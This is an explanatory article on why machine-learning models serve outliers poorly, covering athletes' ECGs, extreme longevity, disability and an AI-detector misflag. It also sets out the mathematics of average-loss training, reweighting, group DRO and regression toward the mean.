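# How AI models fail people at the extremes of human variation

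## What it means to be far from the average

In machine learning, a computer program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all current AI works this way, including software that reads heart tracings and chatbots that write text. Most of the examples are common cases, so these systems tend to work best for people who resemble many others and can fail people who resemble few, though they give some unusual people better help than existed before. Four groups show the different ways this happens: elite athletes, people with rare diseases, the very old, and people with unusual cognitive profiles (uncommon patterns of mental strengths and difficulties).

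### Four people

*Exercise-Induced Arrhythmia or Munchausen Syndrome in a Marathon Runner?* describes a member of a national ultramarathon team who noticed unexplained jumps on his sports heart-rate monitor, along with palpitations and weakness. Numerous electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), scans and exercise tests failed to catch an abnormal rhythm, though his physicians eventually confirmed one. The tests also showed that every chamber of his heart was moderately enlarged and its walls were slightly thick. The abnormal rhythm was a real and separate fault, but the physicians considered the heart's size and thickness normal for him, and even expected, after years of training.

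Another runner, aged 38, had the disease that an athlete's heart can resemble. Screening before competition found irregular rhythms and an abnormal ECG, and a genetic test then found a mutation in the plakophilin-2 gene. *May Strenuous Endurance Sports Activity Damage the Cardiovascular System of Healthy Athletes?* reports the diagnosis as arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. AI played no part in this diagnosis, but a model would face the same difficulty as the doctors. Singstad (2022), in *Norwegian Endurance Athlete ECG Database*, notes that athletic changes are hard to tell from several such diseases, and that false alarms are a serious problem because the diseases are rare.

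Maria Branyas Morera, a Catalan woman, lived for 117 years and 168 days. Santos-Pujol, Noguera Castells and colleagues (2025), in *The multiomics blueprint of the individual with the most extreme lifespan*, examined her genes, proteins and gut bacteria. They found worn telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten with age, but also low inflammation and chemical marks on her DNA typical of a younger person. Ageing clocks are statistical models that estimate age from such marks. New Atlas reports that one clock's estimate was about 23 years below her true age; Ara's *The Catalan super-grandmother had genetics that we haven't found in anyone else* gives 15 years. The gap may reflect her biology, or it may partly be error in a model trained on almost nobody her age.

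Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York State, is on the autism spectrum (Kovac, 2026, *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*). He also has language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 2024 the detection software Turnitin rated his history essay 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classified it as human-written, Newsday reported. His professor gave him a zero. In January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear his record and faulted its handling of the case, including its failure to consider the other two detectors. Newby had argued that his disabilities, and the tutoring he receives for them, shaped the essay's style, according to Newsday's earlier coverage. That is plausible, but the ruling doesn't establish why Turnitin gave the essay that score.

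### How a model learns from examples

Suppose developers want software that sorts ECGs into normal and abnormal. They collect thousands of recordings, and cardiologists label each one. The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which start at arbitrary values. A training program puts a recording through the formula, compares the output with the cardiologist's label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across all the recordings, many times. The final numbers are the ones that kept errors low on the examples, and rare kinds of recording have had little influence on them. A chatbot's training begins in much the same way, with the next word of a text in place of the label.

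A model's training distribution is the mix of people and cases it learned from. If a developer plots one trait across that mix, such as resting pulse, most people cluster in the middle, and the tail is the far end where few people lie. An outlier is a person whose traits, or combination of traits, lie where the data are sparse. In the extreme case, the training data contain nothing comparable. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driverless car whose pedestrian detector was trained on images that include nobody in a wheelchair, and which will therefore probably not classify a wheelchair user as a pedestrian.

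Many models attach a confidence level to each answer, such as "abnormal, 90%". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right, so a well-calibrated model is right in about 900 of every 1,000 cases to which it assigns 90%. A model can meet this standard overall and still be overconfident about outliers. If 980 of the 1,000 cases are ordinary and 20 are outliers, the model could be right about 892 of the ordinary cases and only 8 of the outliers and still reach 900.

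A system can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers. (Many machine-learning papers call this coverage, which means something different in statistics.) A system that answers 950 of 1,000 cases has an answer rate of 95%. Whether that is good for outliers depends on who the other 50 people are and whether someone competent takes over their cases.

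### Rare people and far people

In *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, Jutta Treviranus describes testing several models for guiding automated vehicles in 2015. Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, used a scene based on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards through intersections. Every model would have driven into the friend. The developers invited Treviranus to test the models again after training them on more data about wheelchair users. The models then made the same mistake with greater confidence, because the new examples showed wheelchairs moving forwards. The developers had corrected the shortage of wheelchair users in the data, but the friend was also unusual among wheelchair users, and the new data made that problem worse. Treviranus gives no confidence figures and doesn't name the systems, and an anecdote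 from 2015 doesn't show how vehicles now on the road behave.

People are rare if few like them exist or appear in the data, and far from the average if their measurements differ greatly from everybody else's. A person can be rare without being far from the average, like the carrier of an uncommon mutation whose ECG still looks ordinary. Distance also depends on the comparison group. *Adaptive Changes in Endurance Athletes*, a review of how training alters the heart, lists a resting pulse as low as 30 beats a minute among the findings that can be normal in an endurance athlete. That pulse is far from the average in the general population, but much less extreme among the 28 Norwegian rowers, kayakers and cyclists Singstad recorded, who trained for about 800 hours a year.

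The obvious remedy for rarity is to collect more examples, if they can be found. Being far from the average poses a further problem because the model has to extend a pattern to cases where it has few or no examples, which works only if the pattern still holds there. A formula that converts centimetres to inches works for a person of any height, but one that estimates disease from heart size may be right for most patients and wrong for a rower, whose heart may be enlarged by training.

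### One extreme trait, or many ordinary ones

A person can be unusual because of one extreme trait, such as a pulse of 30, but most people are unusual in some way if enough traits are measured. Suppose a person is ordinary on a trait if they fall in the central 95% of the population. If traits are independent, meaning that one gives no information about another, the chance of being ordinary on all of $n$ traits is $0.95^n$. That chance is about 49% for 14 traits, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50, so with 14 or more traits, most people are unusual on at least one.

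Real traits are correlated. Tall people, for example, tend to have long arms. If 20 traits were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one trait, and 95% of people would be ordinary on all of them. If the traits instead followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, about 58% of people would be ordinary on all 20. Correlation concentrates extreme measurements in fewer people without reducing their total number, since 5% of people still fall outside the range on each trait. In this example, people with at least one extreme measurement have about 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.6 if the traits were independent.

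The best-known demonstration of the many-traits effect comes from the US Air Force. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel and asked how many men were about average on ten of them. He chose dimensions useful for designing clothes, although popular retellings describe a study of pilots and cockpits. He expected much the same result from measurements suited to cockpits or seats. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the mean, a band that holds roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men. He then applied the ten measurements one after another. The right-hand column below shows the result expected if the measurements were independent, calculated by multiplying together the shares of men who were average on each one alone.

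| Measurement added | Men still average on everything so far | Expected if traits were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
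| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Because the measurements were correlated, many more men remained through the successive rounds than if the measurements had been independent, but none remained at the end. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who passed nine rounds, and only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population.

Daniels's numbers support the claim that hardly anyone is average on every measurement, but they don't show that everyone is an outlier. He used a narrow band around the average, and a man slightly outside it is still fairly ordinary. If he had used the central 95%, about 2,400 of the 4,063 men would have been inside the range on all ten measurements, even if the traits were independent. A model may work well for someone who isn't average if it has plenty of examples on all sides of that person.

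When traits are correlated, a person can also be an outlier by breaking a pattern that nearly everyone else follows. If two traits have a correlation of 0.9, someone 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other is unremarkable on each. But the two scores differ by 3, and that difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 in the population, so the combination is almost unheard of. Branyas was a similar case. Kordowitzki and Ying (2026), in *The pursuit of understanding human longevity*, stress that she had markers of both advanced age and preserved health, which look contradictory. Checking each trait against its own normal range would miss most of what made her unusual.

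### Three neighbouring problems

Models also do worse for some large demographic groups. Whittaker and colleagues mention diagnostic systems that work poorly on dark skin and hiring software that marked down women's résumés. These groups contain millions or billions of people, most of whom are not outliers within their own group. Developers can usually get more examples from such groups if they want them. This problem overlaps with the problem of outliers when a large group is scarce in the data, and a member of any group can also be an outlier.

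Severe illness in an otherwise ordinary person is different again. A heart attack produces extreme readings, but hospitals record heart attacks all the time. Singstad notes that the public ECG collections come mainly from clinics, so a large part of the people in them are ill. A healthy rower is the odd one out there, and because some of the rower's features also occur in sick patients, Singstad expects that a model could fail. (He offered his recordings as a way to test this and did not run the test himself.)

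Security researchers study inputs that somebody has deliberately manipulated, for instance by changing a few pixels so that a model mislabels a picture. Outliers haven't manipulated anything, but a system built to catch cheats may treat their honest but unusual behaviour as evidence of cheating. Treviranus warns in *The AI Magnifying Mirror* that exam-monitoring software flags divergent behaviour as suspicious.

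### Whether a group average can describe disabled people

Treviranus argues that developers' usual way of looking for unfairness, comparing a group with everyone else, fails for disabled people. For decades she has asked people what they need to thrive and participate fully. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she describes the plotted answers as a "human starburst": 80% of the points cluster in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% scatter across the rest. Points at the edge are far from the centre and from one another. Disabled people therefore have no shared marker in the data except their distance from the mean, and each is in effect "an N of 1", a study with one participant. An average over them describes none of them, and harm to any one of them looks like an anecdote, too small to count statistically.

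The starburst is best treated as an illustration, since Treviranus gives no sample size or method for measuring the space. But others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Whittaker and colleagues note that disability covers a vast number of conditions, some of which come and go within a day, and that adding categories to a dataset won't capture them. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability human rights scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that representative data may be practically impossible for some groups. Collecting it also puts people with unusual combinations of traits at risk, because they are easy to re-identify.

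Treviranus argues that AI would decide against outliers even if every group appeared in the data in its true proportion. She is right that a one-in-a-million person would still be one in a million in proportional data. Her stronger claim, that statistical findings are simply wrong at the edges, goes too far, because a finding can still hold there if the pattern continues. She says that automatic captions and image recognition greatly benefit deaf and blind people, but that these tools also work best for users nearer the average.

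The main reply is that nobody can demonstrate harm without counting it across people. Duell-Piening acknowledges that the United Nations committee on disability rights has mostly championed disability data as a way to address discrimination. Whittaker and colleagues cite an experiment in which software rated text that mentioned disability as more toxic and more negative. The researchers grouped texts by whether they mentioned disability, so the comparison did not require disabled people to resemble one another.

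Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates averaging people's traits from averaging a system's errors. If 40 people have 40 different speech impairments and a voice assistant can't understand 30 of them, their average voice belongs to nobody, but the 75% failure rate is still a damning fact about the assistant. It gives little guidance, though, about whether the assistant will understand a 41st person. Treviranus's own centre is working on a "Trust Meter" to help operators tell when a person lies outside the data behind a system. A developer could similarly count errors by people's distance from that data, whether or not they share a diagnosis. The developer would first have to decide which measurements go into the distance, since a wheelchair moving backwards might look ordinary if direction were left out.

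## How training for average accuracy neglects rare people

Rare people have little influence on a trained model because of the quantity that developers ask the training program to make small. A loss function scores how wrong a single answer is, for example by squaring the error. Write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for its answer about person $i$, and $y_i$ for the truth. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ people in the data:

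$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the same average broken down by group, where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $L_g$ is its own average loss. A group that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, even if errors would harm its members most. The shares may not match the real population. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the medical tests they have had, notes that the shares reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests.

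### One answer for two groups

Suppose 99% of people have a true value of 0, 1% have a true value of 10, and the model must predict the same number, $c$, for everyone. With squared error, the average loss is $0.99c^2 + 0.01(10-c)^2$, which is lowest at $c = 0.1$. That prediction is off by 0.1 for the common group and by 9.9 for the rare one, an extreme case of regression toward the mean. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the best prediction is 5, which is off by 5 for both. This roughly halves the rare group's error, but it multiplies the common group's error by fifty and raises the average squared error from 0.99 to 25.

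If the model is also given each person's group, it can predict 0 for one group and 10 for the other. How the groups are weighted then makes no difference, because the error is already zero for both.

The remaining problem is a shortage of data on rare people. Suppose the data contain 990 common people, whose values average 0, and 10 rare people, whose values average 10, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. The model's estimate of the average will typically be off by about 0.1 for the common group and about 0.95 for the rare group. Counting each rare person 99 times doesn't reduce that error, because there are still only ten measurements.

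A model can perform poorly on a rare group because its inputs don't distinguish the group's members from the majority, so its predictions are a compromise between the two, or because its training data includes too few of the group's members. Weighting the training examples differently changes the compromise, and adding an input that separates the groups can make it unnecessary, but neither helps much when there are too few examples.

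### The Average Patient Fallacy

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that average loss is the wrong objective for medicine. They begin with a real patient, a healthy woman of 23 whose lungs failed after she took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The hospital's AI warning system had learned mostly from lung failure due to sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it never raised an alert. Their argument goes roughly like this:

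1. Training minimises expected loss, in which each kind of patient counts in proportion to its frequency.
2. Patients are a mixture of a large common cluster and a small rare one, whose share $\pi$ is well below 1%.
3. Rare cases therefore have little effect on training. In symbols, $\|\bar g_{\text{rare}}\| \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\|\bar g_{\text{common}}\|$.
4. As $\pi$ shrinks, the finished model approaches the one that common patients alone would have produced.
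5. Prevalence is a poor guide to importance, because a rare case may be deadlier than a common one or more informative for research.
6. Medicine owes every patient the best possible care, so developers should write clinical priorities into the objective.

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the loss per case within a group. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a case pushes on each adjustable number. The inequality is wrong for a finished model. Training settles where the pushes from the two groups cancel:

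$$(1-\pi)\,\bar g_{\text{common}} + \pi\,\bar g_{\text{rare}} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \|\bar g_{\text{rare}}\| = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\|\bar g_{\text{common}}\|.$$

With $\pi$ at 1%, the average rare case pushes 99 times as hard as the average common case, while the inequality allows it at most one ninety-ninth as much. In the one-number example, at $c = 0.1$, each common person's gradient is 0.2 and each rare person's is −19.8, so it takes 99 common people to balance one rare person. Reading the inequality as a claim about each group's total push doesn't rescue it, since the totals are equal at that point. That reading does work when every case pushes about equally hard, as at $c = 5$, and this may be roughly true early in some training runs. (The cancellation is exact only if the developer adds no penalty term and lets training run to the end.)

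The claim about the limit holds up better, but only where the model has to compromise between groups. In the one-number example the best answer is $10\pi$, which goes to zero as the rare group shrinks. If the model receives group membership as an input, its best answer for the rare group stays at 10 however small the group is. The paper's own example of lung cancer shows the difference. Mutations in a gene called EGFR occur in 10 to 15% of non-small-cell lung cancers in Western populations, and nearly 70% of those patients respond to a class of drugs that helps about 10% of unselected patients. Azhir and colleagues say that training on the whole population dilutes this signal, which is true if nobody has recorded the mutation. A model that receives the mutation as an input can learn both response rates, so here a genetic test would help more than a new training objective.

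The mathematics supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Minimizing average loss makes a model less accurate for rare people when it must compromise between groups, and some training methods also learn rare cases late. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show this delay in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, using a toy problem where each group has its own parameter and no compromise is needed. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, a fraction $(1-\alpha\pi)^t$ of the initial error remains after $t$ steps for a group that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data. With $\alpha = 1$, a group with 99% of the data gets down to 1% of its initial error in one step, while a group with 1% of the data needs 459 steps. A much larger step size would make the model's answers for the common group unstable.

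This delay depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the model. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, rescales its steps so that they are much less sensitive to how often something appears in the training data. Kunstner and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 examples in each of the ten original classes, plus about 10,000 invented classes with five examples each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the invented classes, while Adam made progress on both sets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that a newer optimiser, Muon, does even better than Adam on rarely seen facts. The digit experiment measured how well the models fitted their training data, and a model that fits five examples of a class can still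 fail on new ones.

The paper's practical proposals don't depend on the faulty inequality. Its rare-case performance gap is a model's performance on common cases minus its performance on rare ones. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plain-language summary from Massachusetts General Hospital, gives the example of a model that is right on 95% of typical cases and 60% of rare ones, a gap of 35 points. The rare-case calibration error is the average difference, among rare cases only, between the model's confidence and how often it is right. For the 20 outliers in the earlier calibration example, where the model got 8 right at 90% confidence, that error is 50 points. Both measures take little computation, but someone must first decide who counts as rare.

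The paper also proposes multiplying each case's loss by a clinical weight. The weight is a baseline plus three terms, each with its own coefficient: the patient's risk of death, how much researchers could learn from the case, and a correction for inequity. A missed case of a deadly disease would then add more to the loss than a missed case of a mild one. The benefit of these weights depends on how models respond to weighting.

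### Reweighting and worst-group training

The simplest form of reweighting makes every group count equally. With $K$ groups, each member of a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight $1/(Kn_g)$. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) studies this approach in a heart failure algorithm.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

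$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

The training program starts with equal group weights. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. This shifts weight toward groups with high losses. In the one-number example, group DRO gives 5, the same as equal weights, but the two methods give different results when some groups are harder to fit than others.

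Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared them on three tasks, each with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water. In CelebA, it has to identify hair colour, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

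| Task and smallest training group | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: 56 waterbirds on land | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA: 1,387 blond men | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: 1,521 pairs with a negation where one sentence follows from the other | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

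Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Giving each group equal weight worked nearly as well on the photographs but failed on the sentences, apparently because training emphasized one rare group to the detriment of others.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Sagawa and colleagues got these results only by stopping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. A large network can usually fit every training example, including rare ones. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and so is any weighted average of the losses, which leaves little loss for reweighting or group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on new CelebA photographs was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO, although both models were almost perfect on the photographs they had trained on. A strong penalty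 on large parameter values raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% under group DRO, but with the same penalty it was 37.8% under ordinary training.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with importance weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights mattered early on, but after enough passes through the data most of them made no visible difference. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that had identical importance weights but different random starting values.

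Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in certain models, giving some examples more weight produces the same final model as ordinary training (called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples. Many parameter settings fit all the examples, but gradient descent can change the parameters only by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one of the settings it can reach fits every example, so training ends there whatever the weights on the examples. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks and found that adding a small regularisation penalty doesn't help, because the penalty makes a difference only when it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on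 its training data. The result may not apply to every way of scoring errors. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations in neural networks all used one family of loss functions, which includes the usual one for classification.

### Results on patients and in recent work

In the largest test on health records, no method beat ordinary training on all the data, with few exceptions. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used records of 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and about 52,000 intensive-care patients elsewhere to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. They compared ordinary training with separate models for each subgroup, balanced sampling and several versions of group DRO. One exception was balanced sampling, which improved calibration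 for Black patients when predicting deaths at Stanford. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the subgroups that do badly, or measuring more about them.

One likely reason the hospital results differ from those for the bird photographs is that the signs that a patient is dying are probably similar across most demographic groups, whereas a landscape that helps a model recognise most waterbirds misleads it about the rest. The hospital subgroups were also large. Black patients, the smallest racial group reported separately at Stanford, numbered 8,189. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that extreme imbalance might have given a different result.

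In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a far smaller group. Only five of their 734 training scans of the chest came from women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. For this group, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.25 with a weighted loss, 0.46 with focal loss (which gives more weight to examples the model finds hard) and 0.64 with the best version of group DRO, which adds a penalty to keep the weight from piling up on a single group. But at penalty strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the scores were 0.53, 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32. The validation set had only 155 scans, so the peak may well be luck. Giving five scans more weight also adds no variety. *Class-Aware Universum Inspired Re-Balance Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) argues that repeating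 rare examples makes their gradients larger but hardly changes their direction.

Other recent results are mixed. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO lowered losses in a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a modified version lowered them by a further 34% on average. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that group DRO usually helped on small datasets, though on one of them the minority gained while accuracy fell for majority groups.

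Some forms of reweighting can harm a small group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests a popular method that weights people so that group membership and outcome look unrelated in the training data. In one simulation, 20% of people belonged to a group with a disease prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The method counted each sick member of the smaller group as about 0.8 of a person, because disease was more common in that group than overall. With reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the smaller group's cases, up from 30.7%. The gap between the two groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from this increase in missed cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have reported an improvement. When the smaller group had the lower prevalence, the method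 helped it considerably.

### How much accuracy to give up, and who decides

Sagawa and colleagues' results on hair colour allow a rough estimate of how many errors group DRO adds for each one it removes. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. If they were the worst-served group under ordinary training, and the test photographs had a similar mix, then for every 100,000 photographs group DRO removed about 350 errors on blond men and added about 2,350 on everyone else. That is nearly seven new errors for each one removed. Few people would accept this for hair colour, but it might be acceptable for a rare and deadly disease when the added errors are false alarms that a second test can correct.

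Azhir and colleagues consider worst-case training too conservative for the clinic because it may sacrifice a lot of performance on common conditions. They would minimise the loss on common cases plus $\lambda$ times the loss on rare ones, without letting performance on common cases fall below a set baseline. They call the choice of $\lambda$ political and ask who decides that one rare disease merits a value of 10 and another 2. They propose a panel like those that write clinical guidelines, with clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists. Different hospitals could choose different values, and anyone who wanted $\lambda$ near zero would have to justify it.

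A panel would need to know exactly what $\lambda$ multiplies. If both losses are averages within their groups, as they seem to be in the formula, the answer in the one-number example is $10\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 1 already weights the groups equally, and a $\lambda$ of 10 gives an answer of 9.1, which leaves 99% of people with an error of 9.1. The baseline is supposed to prevent that, but if it is the ordinary model's own performance, the answer can't rise above 0.1. The panel's choice of baseline therefore matters at least as much as its choice of $\lambda$.

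Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to a different practice, which they call levelling down. Suppose a model is given each patient's group and is off by 3 for the rare group because it has too little data on that group. A developer can close the gap by making the model worse for common patients until it is off by 3 for them too. The rare-case performance gap would then be zero, but nobody would be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum standards, such as a minimum share of cancers that the model must detect in every group.

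A minimum standard is a better target than a small gap, because a developer can't meet it by making the model less accurate for another group. But where the model must compromise between groups, someone still has to choose the standard. In the one-number example, reducing the rare group's error to 6 means an error of 4 for the common group. If the model does badly for a group because it has too little data on them, the standard may be impossible to meet with the data at hand, and the sensible responses are to collect more or to avoid using the model for those patients.

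### People who belong to no listed group

Weights, panels and minimum standards all require a list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows the danger of leaving one out. Ordinary training finds the model with the lowest average loss over everybody. If another model does at least as well on every listed group and better on some, it must do worse on people outside the list, because otherwise its average loss would be lower still.

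Researchers have tried to find the groups automatically. Just Train Twice, a method that *Beyond Metadata* (2026) uses for comparison, trains a model briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the neglected minority, and trains again with more weight on them. Estimated groups can work about as well as true ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested a new method with estimated groups on five benchmarks. The method averaged 72.6% on the worst group, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with the true groups. But automatic methods can only find groups that have members in the data.

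A person can also belong to a listed group and be unusual within it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the researchers kept the same groups but changed the make-up of the minority group, for example by altering which bird species it contained. Most existing methods became less accurate on the worst-performing group. The accuracy of one method that had done very well on the original CelebA data dropped by about 35%.

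Treviranus's friend, who pushes her wheelchair backwards, is in this position, which is why more data on wheelchair users didn't help her. Suppose the data contain 99 wheelchair users who move forwards and one who moves backwards. Giving wheelchair users as much weight as all other pedestrians still leaves 99 moving forwards for every one moving backwards, so a model that predicts one direction for every wheelchair faces the one-number problem again within the group. An input that showed which way the chair was moving might help more than any weight.

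Treviranus's own remedy doesn't use groups. In an experiment she calls the "lawnmower of justice", her team cut the top off the bell curve, removing some of the advantage people get from resembling many others, so that data at the edges had more influence on the model. She describes the model as very early and gives no measurements. The method would raise the relative weight of anyone unusual, whether or not they belong to a labelled group, which is an advantage over group DRO. It can't supply examples of people who are missing from the data entirely, and it also gives more weight to mistaken records, since a typing error in a patient's file can look like an outlier.

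## Predictions pulled toward the average: the very old

Better weights and more examples can reduce a model's errors for rare people, but they cannot eliminate regression toward the mean. If the inputs carry only part of the information about a quantity, even the best possible model for minimising squared error will, on average, place people at the extremes too close to the middle. Models that estimate age from the body are useful for studying this error because researchers usually know each person's true age.

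### Why the best predictor compresses extremes

*Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model whose inputs contain no information about age does best by predicting the average age for everyone, which is too high for young people and too low for old people. A model with perfect inputs makes neither error. Real models fall in between, and a short derivation shows exactly where.

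Let $Y$ be a person's true age, $X$ their ECG and $\mu$ the mean age. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, the average age of everybody with that ECG. Write $Y = m(X) + \varepsilon$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ has no correlation with $m(X)$, since any correlation would be information that could have improved the prediction. The variance of age therefore splits into two parts, and $R^2$ is the share that the predictions account for:

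$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon), \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Now plot the predictions against the true ages and fit a straight line. Its slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, m + \varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = R^2.$$

If the relation is linear, the average prediction for people of true age $y$ is $\mu + R^2(y - \mu)$. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* (Le, Kuplicki and colleagues, 2018) uses the same split to show that the errors of any imperfect age model must be correlated with age. Real data can come very close to this formula. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, which estimates the ages of people between 7 and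 20 from brain scans, reports an $R^2$ of 0.76 and a slope of 0.77.

For an ECG model with a mean age of 51 and an $R^2$ of 0.70, the average prediction for a 95-year-old is $51 + 0.70 \times 44$, or about 82. The average prediction for a 20-year-old is about 29.

In another sense these predictions are right, because the people to whom the model assigns an age of 82 have an average true age of 82. Few of them are 95, since people in their seventies and eighties are far more numerous and some have ECGs like those of 95-year-olds. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) draws the same distinction for the temperature of dust in galaxies, and attributes the pull to information missing from the measurements. So the pull doesn't depend on anything specific to ageing.

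Removing the pull increases the typical error (root mean square). If true ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the best predictor in the ECG example has a typical error of about 11 years. Dividing each prediction's distance from 51 by 0.70 would bring the average for 95-year-olds up to 95, but it would also stretch the errors, raising the typical error to 13 years. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (Lee and Chen, 2024) proves more generally that, up to a certain strength, pulling unbiased predictions toward the mean lowers their squared error. The paper also introduces a training constraint that forces predictions to have the right average for people above the mean and, separately, for people below it. In one simulation, the constraint raised the slope from about 0.44 to 0.92 but increased the typical error from 0.56 to 0.68.

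### Age estimated from the heart

The numbers in the ECG example resemble those of a real model. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained a network on ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service and tested it on 218,169 other patients, whose mean age was 51. The squared correlation between predicted and true age was 0.71.

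Lima and colleagues' model compresses ages less than the formula implies. Its predictions had a standard deviation of 19 years, compared with about 17 for the best predictor with the same correlation. From the reported figures, predicted age rises by about 0.80 years on average for each year of actual age, which puts a 95-year-old at about 87 instead of 82. Both estimates are extrapolations, since nobody in the test data was over 85. Lima and colleagues had also weighted the training records so that each age counted about equally, but the predictions were still pulled considerably toward the average.

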